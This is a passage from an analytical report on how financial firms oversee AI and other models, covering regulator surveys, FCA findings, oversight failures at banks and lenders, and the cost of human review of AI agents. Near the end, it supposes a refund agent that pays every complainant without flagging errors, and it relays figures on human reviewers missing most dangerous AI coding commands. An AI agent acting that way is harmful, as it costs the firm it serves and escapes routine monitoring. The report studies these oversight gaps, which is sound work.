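| Firms that use AI | 75% of 118 firms | 86% of 196 firms |
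| Systems supplied by third parties | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Third-party share of the most material systems | 35% | 53% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026) | 17% of uses | 56% of systems |
| Full or broad autonomy | 2% of uses | 2% of firms, for agents |

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators caution against direct comparison because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. A change in the mix of firms can by itself move the adoption figure. In the Bank of England's 2024 report, 95% of the 19 insurers and 94% of the 18 international banks used AI, or about 35 of 37 firms. The share among the other 81 respondents works out at about 66%. If insurers and international banks had made up half of the respondents instead of 31%, adoption would have been about 80%, even if no firm had changed its use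 of AI. AI use has almost certainly grown since 2024, but some of the 11-point rise may come from differences in which firms replied.

The two figures of 2% count different things, so their match is not evidence that nothing has changed. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms that had deployed at least one broadly autonomous agent. A bank with 500 systems and one such agent would count fully towards the second figure and hardly at all towards the first.

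Percentages of systems also give big firms a lot of weight. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey and 62% of the highly material ones, according to Lewis Silkin. Percentages of firms have the opposite problem, because they give a small building society the same weight as a global bank.

### Controls before and after launch

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% reported a central governance or model risk forum. Firms also widely reported that staff review a system and a person approves it before launch, and that they check suppliers. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, without which a firm is likely to miss drift. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential data.

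The monitoring figure is fairly believable because firms were admitting a weakness to their own regulators. They had reason to overstate their controls, so the true share with good monitoring could easily be below half. "Ongoing monitoring" could also mean anything from a daily check with alarm limits to a chart that nobody reviews.

The gap could also have more innocent explanations. Legal 500 describes the controls in question as controls on data risk, so a lender that compares its credit model's predicted and actual defaults every month might not have counted that comparison as one. Many systems are new and may not have reached their first annual review. That could explain missing reviews but not missing monitoring, which should start at launch. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of the reported systems, so some of the unmonitored ones may be minor tools, which the published figures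 do not separate from loan-scoring models.

The 2024 survey seems to give a better picture of monitoring. In it, 88% of firms using AI reported tracking accuracy and related measures, such as the share of a fraud model's alerts that are correct and the share of frauds it catches, while 74% tracked operational efficiency and 72% tracked robustness and stability. The two surveys do not show that monitoring collapsed in two years, because the earlier question asked firms to rate particular measures, and a firm can value accuracy, and measure it during development, without checking it regularly after launch. Neither set of published results shows how many firms measure whether their human reviewers catch errors.

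IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries that also found weak controls after launch. FT Longitude ran the survey with Microsoft and SAS, which sells banks software for managing models and so benefits from alarming figures. Only 19% of the banks monitored model drift in real time, and 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk. Real-time monitoring is the wrong standard for a 12-month loan, though, because monthly checks work almost as well. More worrying, 42% had no defined kill switch for AI models that cross preset limits. Staff at those banks who spot a serious fault must first work out who may stop the model and how, while it goes on making decisions.

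### Systems built in-house and bought

Firms understand their own systems far better than those they buy. In the 2026 survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, though some of these firms may also test the systems, for example by running past cases through them.

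Even the 77% is too low, since nearly a quarter of firms did not claim deep understanding of systems they had built themselves. Some of those systems may run on another company's foundation model, so that the firm wrote only the outer layer.

In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The question covered both systems firms had built and systems they had bought, and firms mostly attributed their partial understanding to the bought ones. Yet 81% of firms using AI applied some method to explain their models, most often ranking inputs by importance or calculating Shapley values. These methods don't show what data a supplier used or how it will change the model.

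In the SAS survey, 63% of bankers said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. A survey answer doesn't commit them to anything, and a real proposal would still have to get past validators and supervisors. But the result suggests that business heads will often press for the opaque model.

Bought systems can also change after the buyer has approved them. In February 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a forum in which the Bank of England and the FCA meet people from industry, said that firms may have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If an update enters the live system automatically, nobody at the bank proposes a change, so the bank's process for reviewing changes never starts, and its inventory still lists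 the model as approved even though customers are dealing with a different version.

Banks can catch many unannounced supplier updates by rerunning a fixed file of past cases, which can also reveal gradual changes in self-updating models. For example, a bank can send a supplier's fraud model the same 1,000 old payments each night and compare the scores with those it stored at approval. If they differ, the supplier has probably changed something, and staff can ask what. This works less well for generative AI because its answers can vary between runs, so the bank has to decide in advance how much variation is normal.

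Several banks may also receive the same faulty update on the same day. In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers in each category accounted for 79% of reported relationships for cloud and computing and 54% for access to AI models. Firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

### How much firms let agents do

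In the full survey of UK financial firms, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

Suppose a bank's agent refunds disputed fees of up to £20 by itself. People oversee it mainly by setting this limit and checking the refunds afterwards. If the agent can also propose larger refunds that an employee must approve, the bank has added a human in the loop for the most expensive cases.

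Most firms keep agents away from the most sensitive work. In DIGIT's figures, no more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers are spreading faster. 16% of firms send them now, and 34% either send them or plan to.

These answers describe how firms designed their systems. The survey would still count an employee who accepts 99% of an agent's recommendations as a human making the decision with support. Firms also have a motive to describe an agent as less independent than it is, so the 2% figure is less reliable than their admission about monitoring.

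Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. About 30% of the institutions (six) used AI agents in their business and another 25% (five) were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language news report. At 90% of the institutions, staff had connected AI tools to internal systems, so a wrong output could affect those systems as well as mislead a reader. The regulator wants clear limits on what AI systems may access and do, and ways to monitor them and intervene, but it does not require a person to approve every action.

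### What the FCA saw in UK firms

On 19 October 2026, a week before the survey came out, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They include 20 brief case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples create no new expectations beyond existing rules, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out.

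Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* also reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. This qualifies the survey's 94%, because a firm can have a policy that covers all AI and still launch a tool without following it.

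The FCA also found that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed after launch, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). For example, a bank might launch a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and track how many customers rate it as helpful. If the bank later lets the chatbot discuss missed loan payments, those ratings will not show whether customers in financial difficulty got correct information.

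Others accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, which is consistent with the survey's 81%. One firm had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired. Another had built its service so that it could switch providers if its supplier had problems, but this means it must test every model it might switch to.

The FCA is sceptical of human review as a general remedy. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it found that firms can rely too much on manual checks, which give false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. The FCA also warned that review can become box-ticking. The regulator, which has seen inside firms, is making the same criticism that Ben Green made of government policies.

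Some of the good examples are easy to copy. One firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and, before using the new wording, tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms assumed that customers would understand their AI's output. A second firm kept a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. A third set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before launch.

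The case studies show that faults such as adding governance too late happen, but not how often. The FCA calls its examples illustrative and non-exhaustive. It drew them partly from supervision and partly from firms that had joined its testing schemes, such as AI Live Testing, and those firms may well be more careful than most. In the second quarter of 2026 it also used an online survey to ask firms what was working well, so some of its evidence is firms' own opinion.

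### Reviews in Singapore and the euro area

In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how a group of banks managed the risks of their AI models, and it published its observations that December. Banks had set up committees from several departments to oversee AI and were building inventories of their AI systems. They generally required independent validation of their more material systems before launch, and often required a review by colleagues for the rest.

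These findings are two years old and come from before agents were common. They matter mainly because the authority saw inventories and clear accountability at the reviewed banks and then included both in its 2026 guidelines for every firm. A small insurer may reasonably object that practices designed for large banks don't suit it, although the guidelines are less demanding for firms with simple uses.

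In 2025, the European Central Bank held workshops on AI in credit scoring and fraud detection with some of the banks it supervises. Lenders depend more on these models than on most of the systems in the UK survey. Supervisors can ask follow-up questions in a workshop, unlike in a questionnaire, but they still rely on the bank's own account. An inspection in which they choose the files themselves would give stronger evidence.

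### Where the surveys and the reviews agree

The survey and the FCA's examples both suggest that firms have weak control over systems after launch, check them less carefully then than before launch, rely on suppliers' word, and prepare poorly for losing a supplier. The agreement makes these findings somewhat more credible because the two kinds of evidence tend to mislead in different ways. Firms answering a survey have reason to make their controls look good, whereas a supervisor looking for lessons has reason to pick striking failures. The two sources are not fully independent, though, because the FCA helped run the survey.

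This pattern probably arises because a launch has a set date, and a business head who wants the system will push for the approvals it needs. When a monitoring report is due eighteen months later, nobody is pushing for it, and the people who would write it have usually moved on to the next launch.

The surveys and supervisory reviews disagree more about governance before launch. Almost every firm in the full survey had a policy, while the FCA found tools that had gone live without clear governance. Both findings can be true, because a firm that has a policy may still launch a tool without applying it.

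Neither source can show what share of important models gets proper monitoring. A supervisor could estimate it by drawing 30 highly material models at random from firms' inventories and asking for the last three monitoring reports on each, with a record of what staff did about any breach. If the files for 15 of the 30 models had gaps, the true share with gaps would probably lie between about 32% and 68%. That range is wide, but the estimate would be based on whether the reports exist, and firms could not opt out.

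## Cases where oversight failed

Official orders, investigations and company filings can show whether a control worked when a firm needed it, who already knew about the weakness, and what the failure cost, whereas surveys count the firms that report having a control.

Some of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. JPMorgan's risk model used ordinary statistics, Wells Fargo's tool miscalculated legal fees, and Citigroup's weakness was in the software that checks traders' orders. These cases still matter for machine learning because people approve, monitor and stop models in much the same way whatever method the models use. A mistake spread across 500 decision trees would be even harder for them to catch than one in a spreadsheet formula.

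### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Between January and March 2012, its London traders tripled the face value of a portfolio of credit derivatives from about $51 billion to $157 billion. The value of these contracts depends on whether companies can repay their debts. By December the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter in which Senator Carl Levin told bank regulators about a Senate investigation.

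The bank tracked the traders' risk partly with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in one day in ordinary markets. At 95% confidence, the loss should exceed the estimate on about one day in 20. In early 2012 the office adopted a new VaR model. Its developer worked for the traders, had never built such a model and was "rushed", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's report. Bank policy allowed this, and it also allowed him to operate the model and the trading data to be uploaded by hand every day.

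A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never automated the calculations, as CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported from the bank's own investigation. Staff copied and pasted figures from one spreadsheet to another, according to a blog post by Henrico Dolfing (2024). The website Forensic Legibility reports that one formula also divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the measure of how much the market moved. For example, if a rate rises from 98 to 102, the change of 4 is 4% of the average but only 2% of the sum. With everything else equal, a portfolio that could lose $120 million in a day would appear to risk only $60 million and would pass a limit of $100 million.

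A validator who recalculated one day's figures by hand would probably have found the mistake. Forensic Legibility criticizes the approvers for concentrating on whether the new method was defensible and giving too little weight to who had proposed it. The traders' office had asked for a model that made its own positions look safer.

Meanwhile, JPMorgan had an accurate warning from another model, which its quantitative research office used to estimate how much the portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. The estimate more than quadrupled in under seven weeks, reaching $6.3 billion at the end of February 2012. A senior risk manager in the Chief Investment Office called the result "garbage". The head of the research office defended it on 7 March, explaining that the traders had added $33 billion of new derivatives. The head of the Chief Investment Office stopped the trading on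 23 March, after the traders had made some of their most damaging purchases. The risk manager later testified that the forecast had been accurate.

Risk managers inside the office were supposed to challenge the traders, but some did not feel independent enough to do so, and their new chief risk officer was still learning the job. A separate group that checked the traders' valuations was ineffective, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In July the bank added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter. It later paid $1.02 billion in penalties.

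The model was unsound at launch, but the most expensive failure was that competent people saw a correct warning and did not act on it for three weeks. Investors couldn't check anything from the first-quarter accounts because the valuations behind them were wrong.

Levin concluded that regulators should push banks towards standardised models and limit their freedom to design their own. That would have made it harder for the traders' office to choose a flattering method. But it might not have helped with the warning, which came from a model that JPMorgan's own researchers had built.

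### Wells Fargo's mortgage modification tool

Homeowners who fall behind on a mortgage can sometimes keep their home through a loan modification, in which they agree new terms with the lender. Wells Fargo used a tool to decide who qualified under the rules of a US Treasury programme and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The tool overestimated lawyers' fees for homes in foreclosure, which made some eligible borrowers appear ineligible.

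Wells Fargo disclosed in a quarterly filing in August 2018 that a software error had wrongly denied customers mortgage modifications, as reported in HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*. According to the filing, the error lasted from April 2010 until the bank corrected it in October 2015. About 625 customers were denied a modification and about 400 lost their homes, according to the blog post *625 People Denied Mortgage Loan Modifications and 400 Foreclosed On*. The bank set aside $8 million for them, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. That is an average of $12,800 each, which is very little for someone who lost a home, though the bank said it might pay more.

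Three months later the bank revised its account. The error had lasted from March 2010 to April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls, and had affected 870 customers, about 545 of whom lost their homes (Fortune (2018)). The first count had missed 245 of these customers and about 145 of the foreclosures. This suggests that the bank's records made it hard to identify the customers its tool had harmed, even after the bank knew what to look for.

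It is unclear who was responsible for checking the fees, or when the bank understood the problem. If its staff understood the error when they corrected it in October 2015, the bank took nearly three years to tell the public. But they may have fixed the tool without realising that anybody had lost a home because of it.

This error would have been hard to find through ordinary monitoring. The 870 cases averaged about two a week over eight years, too few to show up in a large bank's totals. The tool had been wrong since at least 2010, so staff watching for drift might have seen no change.

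A simple check on individual files would have been better. If 1% of refusals were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The checker would have needed to recalculate the fees from the lawyers' invoices, because rerunning the same files through the tool would only have reproduced the error.

The tool was unsound, and for eight years nobody competent both noticed the problem and fully fixed it. If the tool only applied fixed rules, it would not count as a model under the 2026 American guidance.

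### Two Sigma's altered trading models

The American investment firm Two Sigma uses models to forecast securities prices and decide what to buy and sell for clients. By March 2019, its employees had recognised weaknesses in some of these models that could hurt clients' returns. The firm did not deal with them until August 2023, according to the SEC, which settled charges against it in January 2025.

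Between November 2021 and August 2023, Two Sigma employee Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models that he had created or helped create, according to the complaint described in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). He changed the models' parameters after Two Sigma had approved them and released them for use, according to the indictment reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

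Wu allegedly told the firm that his models produced unique forecasts, when they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly did this to increase his pay, since successful models earned him a larger bonus. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that Wu received $23.5 million as a result and that prosecutors consider him a fugitive. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

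Copying even a good forecast concentrates a firm's bets. Suppose a firm averages ten independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 10%. The typical error of the average is about 3.2%, because the errors partly cancel out. If four of the models secretly copy a fifth, one forecast has half the weight, and the typical error of the average rises to about 5.5%. Managers would still believe they had ten independent forecasts and would size their bets accordingly.

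The changes caused at least $165 million of harm to some clients, which Two Sigma repaid. It also paid $90 million in penalties. It told investors about the losses in October 2023, about two months after it dealt with the weaknesses.

Even good validation could not have prevented this, because the models trading clients' money were no longer the ones that had been approved. A nightly comparison of live parameters with the approved ones could have revealed each change by the next morning, if Wu had no access to the program running it. Monitoring the correlation between the models' forecasts would also have helped.

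Two Sigma's delay before Wu's first alleged change is harder to excuse, because its staff had known about weaknesses in the models for at least two years and eight months by then. People who recognise a weakness often have to rely on colleagues to fix it, who have other priorities while nothing has gone wrong. The SEC also charged Two Sigma with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers. Such rules matter for oversight because regulators may have no other way to learn of a weakness that a private firm has discussed only internally.

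### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one box for the value of an order and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a $444 billion order covering 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

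The trader checked the order's value in one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Software that checks orders should stop when data are missing instead of producing a plausible figure.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. Most came from soft blocks, which traders could override, and the rest from hard blocks, which they could not. Reading every warning at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling through the list. Another box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That was more than 3,000 times the intended value, so a clearer warning would not necessarily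 have prevented the mistake.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The system created | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Remained available to trade until the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
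| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped most of the order, and the trading algorithm slowed the rest by spreading its sales over the day. Human monitors contributed almost nothing. The staff who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were busy calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

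The trader found the error at 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares. By then a major index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but London added it on 13 May 2022, 11 days after the error. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident.

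According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the regulator criticised Citigroup's controls every year from 2018 to 2021. In August 2020 internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks, and warned that this could let through erroneous orders that disrupt the market. In May 2021 the firm generated about 600 repeat orders a second for one share, more than a million in total, before staff intervened. A software change that the business had requested that January had accidentally switched off the safeguard against duplicate orders.

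The firm responded to the criticism by committing to 59 corrective actions in March 2021, and the PRA accepts that it fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had raised before the end of May 2022. But the most important action can be easy to miss in a long list. Nobody seems to have asked which missing control could lead to the most damage, or whether another office already had it.

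The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case. An outsider had repeatedly checked Citigroup's controls, but the claim that competent people would notice problems and act proved false in this case. The 15% threshold shows that a control can also become less effective when nobody changes it.

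### Earnest's lending models

The closest case to the hypothetical lender's business is Earnest, an American student loan company. It used what the Massachusetts attorney general calls artificial intelligence models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had broken consumer protection and fair lending laws (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

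One of the model's inputs was the average default rate of loans to students at the applicant's college. An applicant cannot change that rate, which depends on whether other students repaid their loans. The attorney general alleged that the input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

Suppose a lender would approve 60% of both Black and white applicants if it didn't use colleges' default rates. Colleges with high default rates account for 40% of its Black applicants and 15% of its white applicants, and penalizing applicants from those colleges turns half of their approvals into refusals. The lender now approves 48% of Black applicants and 55.5% of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.86. A lender with estimates of applicants' race can calculate this in an afternoon, but Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

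Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, using what the attorney general calls a "knockout rule". Such rules had been part of a three-stage lending process since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). A validator who tests only the model would miss such a rule, because the software rejects those applicants whatever risk the model estimates.

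The attorney general alleged that Earnest's staff assessed loans arbitrarily and that the company trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. The company's process for overriding the models lacked proper oversight, according to National Law Review. If underwriters had been too harsh on graduates of certain colleges, a model trained on their decisions would score every applicant from those colleges too harshly. Sending difficult cases back to the same underwriters would not correct the error, since they would tend to agree with the model.

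Earnest allegedly had not checked its models for unfair results, so it had no way of knowing that they were unsound at launch. The case does not show that it knew about the unfair results and ignored them. Earnest also allegedly sent rejected applicants inaccurate reasons, which made it harder for outsiders to check the models. Applicants who are given the wrong reason cannot contest the real one or realise that it might be unlawful.

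Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies for responsible use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. The $2.5 million payment is small, and the announcement gives no estimate of how many applicants the company harmed. The reporting requirement will probably do more than the payment to change the company's behaviour.

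### Comparing the causes

| Case | What was wrong | Who was harmed most directly | How long it ran | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | No hard limit on the total value of an order | The firm | 14 minutes | $48 million loss, £61.6 million in fines |
| JPMorgan | Wrong formula and a dismissed forecast | The firm | About three months | $6.2 billion loss, $1.02 billion in penalties |
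| Two Sigma | Parameters changed after approval | Clients | About 21 months | $165 million repaid, $90 million in penalties |
| Wells Fargo | Wrong legal fees | Borrowers | At least five and a half years | $8 million set aside at first |
| Earnest | Untested input and rejection rule | Applicants | Possibly since 2014 | $2.5 million |

The failures that cost the firm money ended soonest. Citigroup's trader saw the firm's position changing on a screen, and JPMorgan's managers watched the losses grow. Nobody at Wells Fargo saw a loss when the tool refused a borrower, and when Earnest refused a good applicant, it lost only some profit it would never have counted. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and trading errors show up faster than lending errors. But the pattern is a reason to worry about the American guidance, which defines model risk by its financial consequences, because staff who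 look mainly for losses to the firm will be slow to find losses to customers.

Only some of these failures were errors in a model or its calculations. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo made calculation errors, and Earnest chose an input without testing its effects. Two Sigma failed to control who could change an approved model, and Citigroup's trading algorithm worked as designed on an order that should never have reached it. A firm that spends its whole oversight budget on validation would be poorly protected against either of the last two failures.

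None of the five failures happened because a model was too complex to understand. JPMorgan's formula fit in one spreadsheet cell, legal fees are easy to add up, and anyone can see why using a college's default rate might disadvantage some groups. Oversight can fail even when a model is simple. These cases don't show that opacity is harmless, though, because investigators are much less likely to find and explain a failure in a model that nobody understands.

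At JPMorgan, Two Sigma and Citigroup, someone inside the firm had raised the problem, or a closely related one, before most of the damage occurred. Studies of how people respond to machine advice usually test individuals with one recommendation, but these warnings were raised in organisations where the person who noticed the problem lacked the authority to fix it or did not persuade the person who had it. JPMorgan's research office could defend its forecast but could not stop another office from trading. Citigroup's auditors could report that nobody checked overrides, but changing the system was up to the business.

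Small ambiguities about who was responsible for oversight mattered in both cases. Citigroup's covering desk took over the alerts in a scheduled handover, but it normally monitored orders from outside clients. JPMorgan's risk managers worked for the office whose risks they were measuring. A firm can test whether responsibility is clear by asking the person named in the inventory, without notice, what they would do if an alarm went off that day, and then asking whoever covers for them the same question.

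Late disclosure made the harm worse mainly for customers. A borrower whom Wells Fargo refused in 2012 could not learn the real reason until 2018, long after many of the foreclosures. An earlier announcement might have given some people time to appeal, though it would not have recovered homes the bank had already sold.

### What published failures leave out

Published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Successes of oversight are rarely published, because a firm has no reason to tell the public when a validator catches a wrong formula before launch or a hard block stops an absurd order. Many failures that harm customers probably never come to light either. Lloyds alone has more than 800 models, so we cannot estimate how often models fail from a handful of published failures across the industry over 15 years.

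The accounts also come from parties with something at stake. Citigroup received a discount for settling early, which gave it a reason not to contest the regulators' version of events. Earnest settled allegations that no court tested. Two Sigma benefits if the public blames one dishonest employee, while the SEC had reason to stress that the firm had known about the weaknesses for years. Wells Fargo supplied its own figures and had to correct them within months. Levin wrote his letter to support stricter capital rules, so he had reason to choose the facts that made JPMorgan's modelling look worst.

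According to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*, a JPMorgan executive blamed "sloppy implementation" and said the calculation mistakes were part of a problem with approval and communication that the bank had since fixed. That account is probably true, but it does little to explain why a risk manager dismissed a correct forecast.

Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. Investigators know that JPMorgan's $6.3 billion forecast came true, but they rarely count the alarming forecasts that proved wrong. Suppose a risk manager receives 50 alarming results a year and one is right. Dismissing all 50 would be correct 98% of the time, but it would still be a terrible policy if checking each one takes a day and the real problem costs billions. To judge the manager fairly, an investigator would need to see all 50 results and how the manager handled each.

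Citigroup had evidence 18 months before the $444 billion order that its traders had learned to ignore pop-up alerts. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk told the firm that the alerts appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That frequency makes it easier to understand why a trader might click through 711 warnings.

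## Generative models and AI agents in finance

A generative model produces new content, such as text, whereas the lender's credit model produces a number. Banks use language models, which generate text, to answer customers' questions and summarise complaints. An AI agent can take a series of actions, such as looking up an account and then refunding a fee, and usually relies on a language model to decide what to do next. Few UK firms let agents act with little human involvement, but more may soon do so. JPMorgan planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention, according to Quartz (2026).

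### What changes when a system writes or acts

A gradient boosting model gives the same applicant the same estimate every time until somebody changes it. A language model usually picks each piece of its answer at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Suppose a bank's chatbot states the right overdraft fee 98% of the time. A validator who asks about the fee 20 times has a 67% chance of getting only right answers. If 1,000 customers a week ask, about 20 of them get the wrong fee.

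Errors also build up when an agent works in steps. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 90% of the time.

A chatbot's answers can vary between runs, so a bank that reruns a fixed set of questions to catch a supplier's unannounced changes needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Suppose the chatbot answers 475 of 500 test questions correctly on average. The standard deviation between runs is then at most about 4.9 answers. A score of 470 is unremarkable, but 460 is about three standard deviations below the average, and staff should ask the supplier what changed. The supplier may not know, because many software companies build their products on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a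 bank can depend on the company that provides the underlying model without having a contract with it.

Validators can check a credit model's estimates against whether borrowers repay. A generated letter to a customer who has fallen behind on a loan has no such outcome to check against, and two good letters may share hardly a sentence. Validators can partly deal with this by splitting quality into points that a person can mark, such as whether the letter gives the correct amount owed and whether it promises anything the bank won't do. The amount owed has a right answer, but two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether the tone is sympathetic enough.

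An AI agent can also do harm without any software fault. For example, a refund agent whose instructions lead it to treat complaints as bad might pay every customer who complains, while still responding quickly and producing no error messages. Monitoring that tracks only response times and crashes would miss the problem.

### How many actions people can approve

Suppose a bank's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day, such as refunds, address changes and small payments. If a person spends two minutes approving each one, the work takes about 667 hours a day, which requires about 95 reviewers working seven hours each. If the agents work every day of the year, the bank needs about 152 full-time staff, each working 1,600 hours a year. With only ten reviewers on duty, each action would get less than 13 seconds, enough to read the amount of a refund but not to check whether the customer was owed it.

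Human review can cost more than the AI. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of that cost, and language model charges made up 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving human review would cut the variable cost by over a third, compared with little more than a tenth from halving the model's price. Banks therefore have a strong financial reason to reduce review, whether or not the review is effective.

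Some evidence from outside finance suggests that having people approve an AI agent's actions one by one works badly. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, relays figures that the AI company Anthropic published about Claude Code, its programming tool. Human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests, though that alone proves little because most commands are probably harmless.

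If 20 of the bank's 20,000 daily actions were dangerous and these rates applied, people would catch about three and the automated check about 18. Having people review the actions the check lets through would catch roughly one more dangerous action every three days, assuming they catch the same share of the cases it misses. The rates may not apply to banks, though, because a programmer who wants to get on with her work has more reason to click "yes" than an employee whose whole job is reviewing payments. Anthropic also published the figures when it made the automated check the default setting, so it had a reason to present the check favorably.

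A rough calculation can show which approvals are worth paying for. At £30 an hour, a two-minute check costs £1. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all errors. If 1% of £20 refunds are wrong, the average loss is 20p per refund and the check saves 10p. If one in 1,000 payments of £10,000 is wrong, the average loss is £10 per payment and the check saves £5. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the check on the large payments saves £1.36, just 36p more than it costs. So a bank needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can judge whether their approval is worth paying for. It also has to count harm to customers, which this calculation leaves out.

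### What a random sample can show

Instead of approving every action, staff can check a random sample afterwards. As with Wells Fargo's refusals, if a sample of 300 contains no errors, staff can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Checking the sample takes ten hours at two minutes a case, and the result hardly depends on whether the agents took 20,000 actions or two million.

| Randomly chosen cases, all correct | Review time | Error rate is probably below | Wrong actions that could remain among 20,000 |
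|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 hours | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 0.1% | 20 |

Reviewing a random sample of 300 actions is a much better use of ten hours than approving the first 300 to arrive. However, calculating an error rate from the sample assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, a sample of 300 with no errors found only supports an error rate below 2%, and if they catch only 13.6%, the rate from Claude Code, it supports one below about 7%. The bank could spend more than two minutes on each case, since 300 cases at ten minutes each take only 50 hours.

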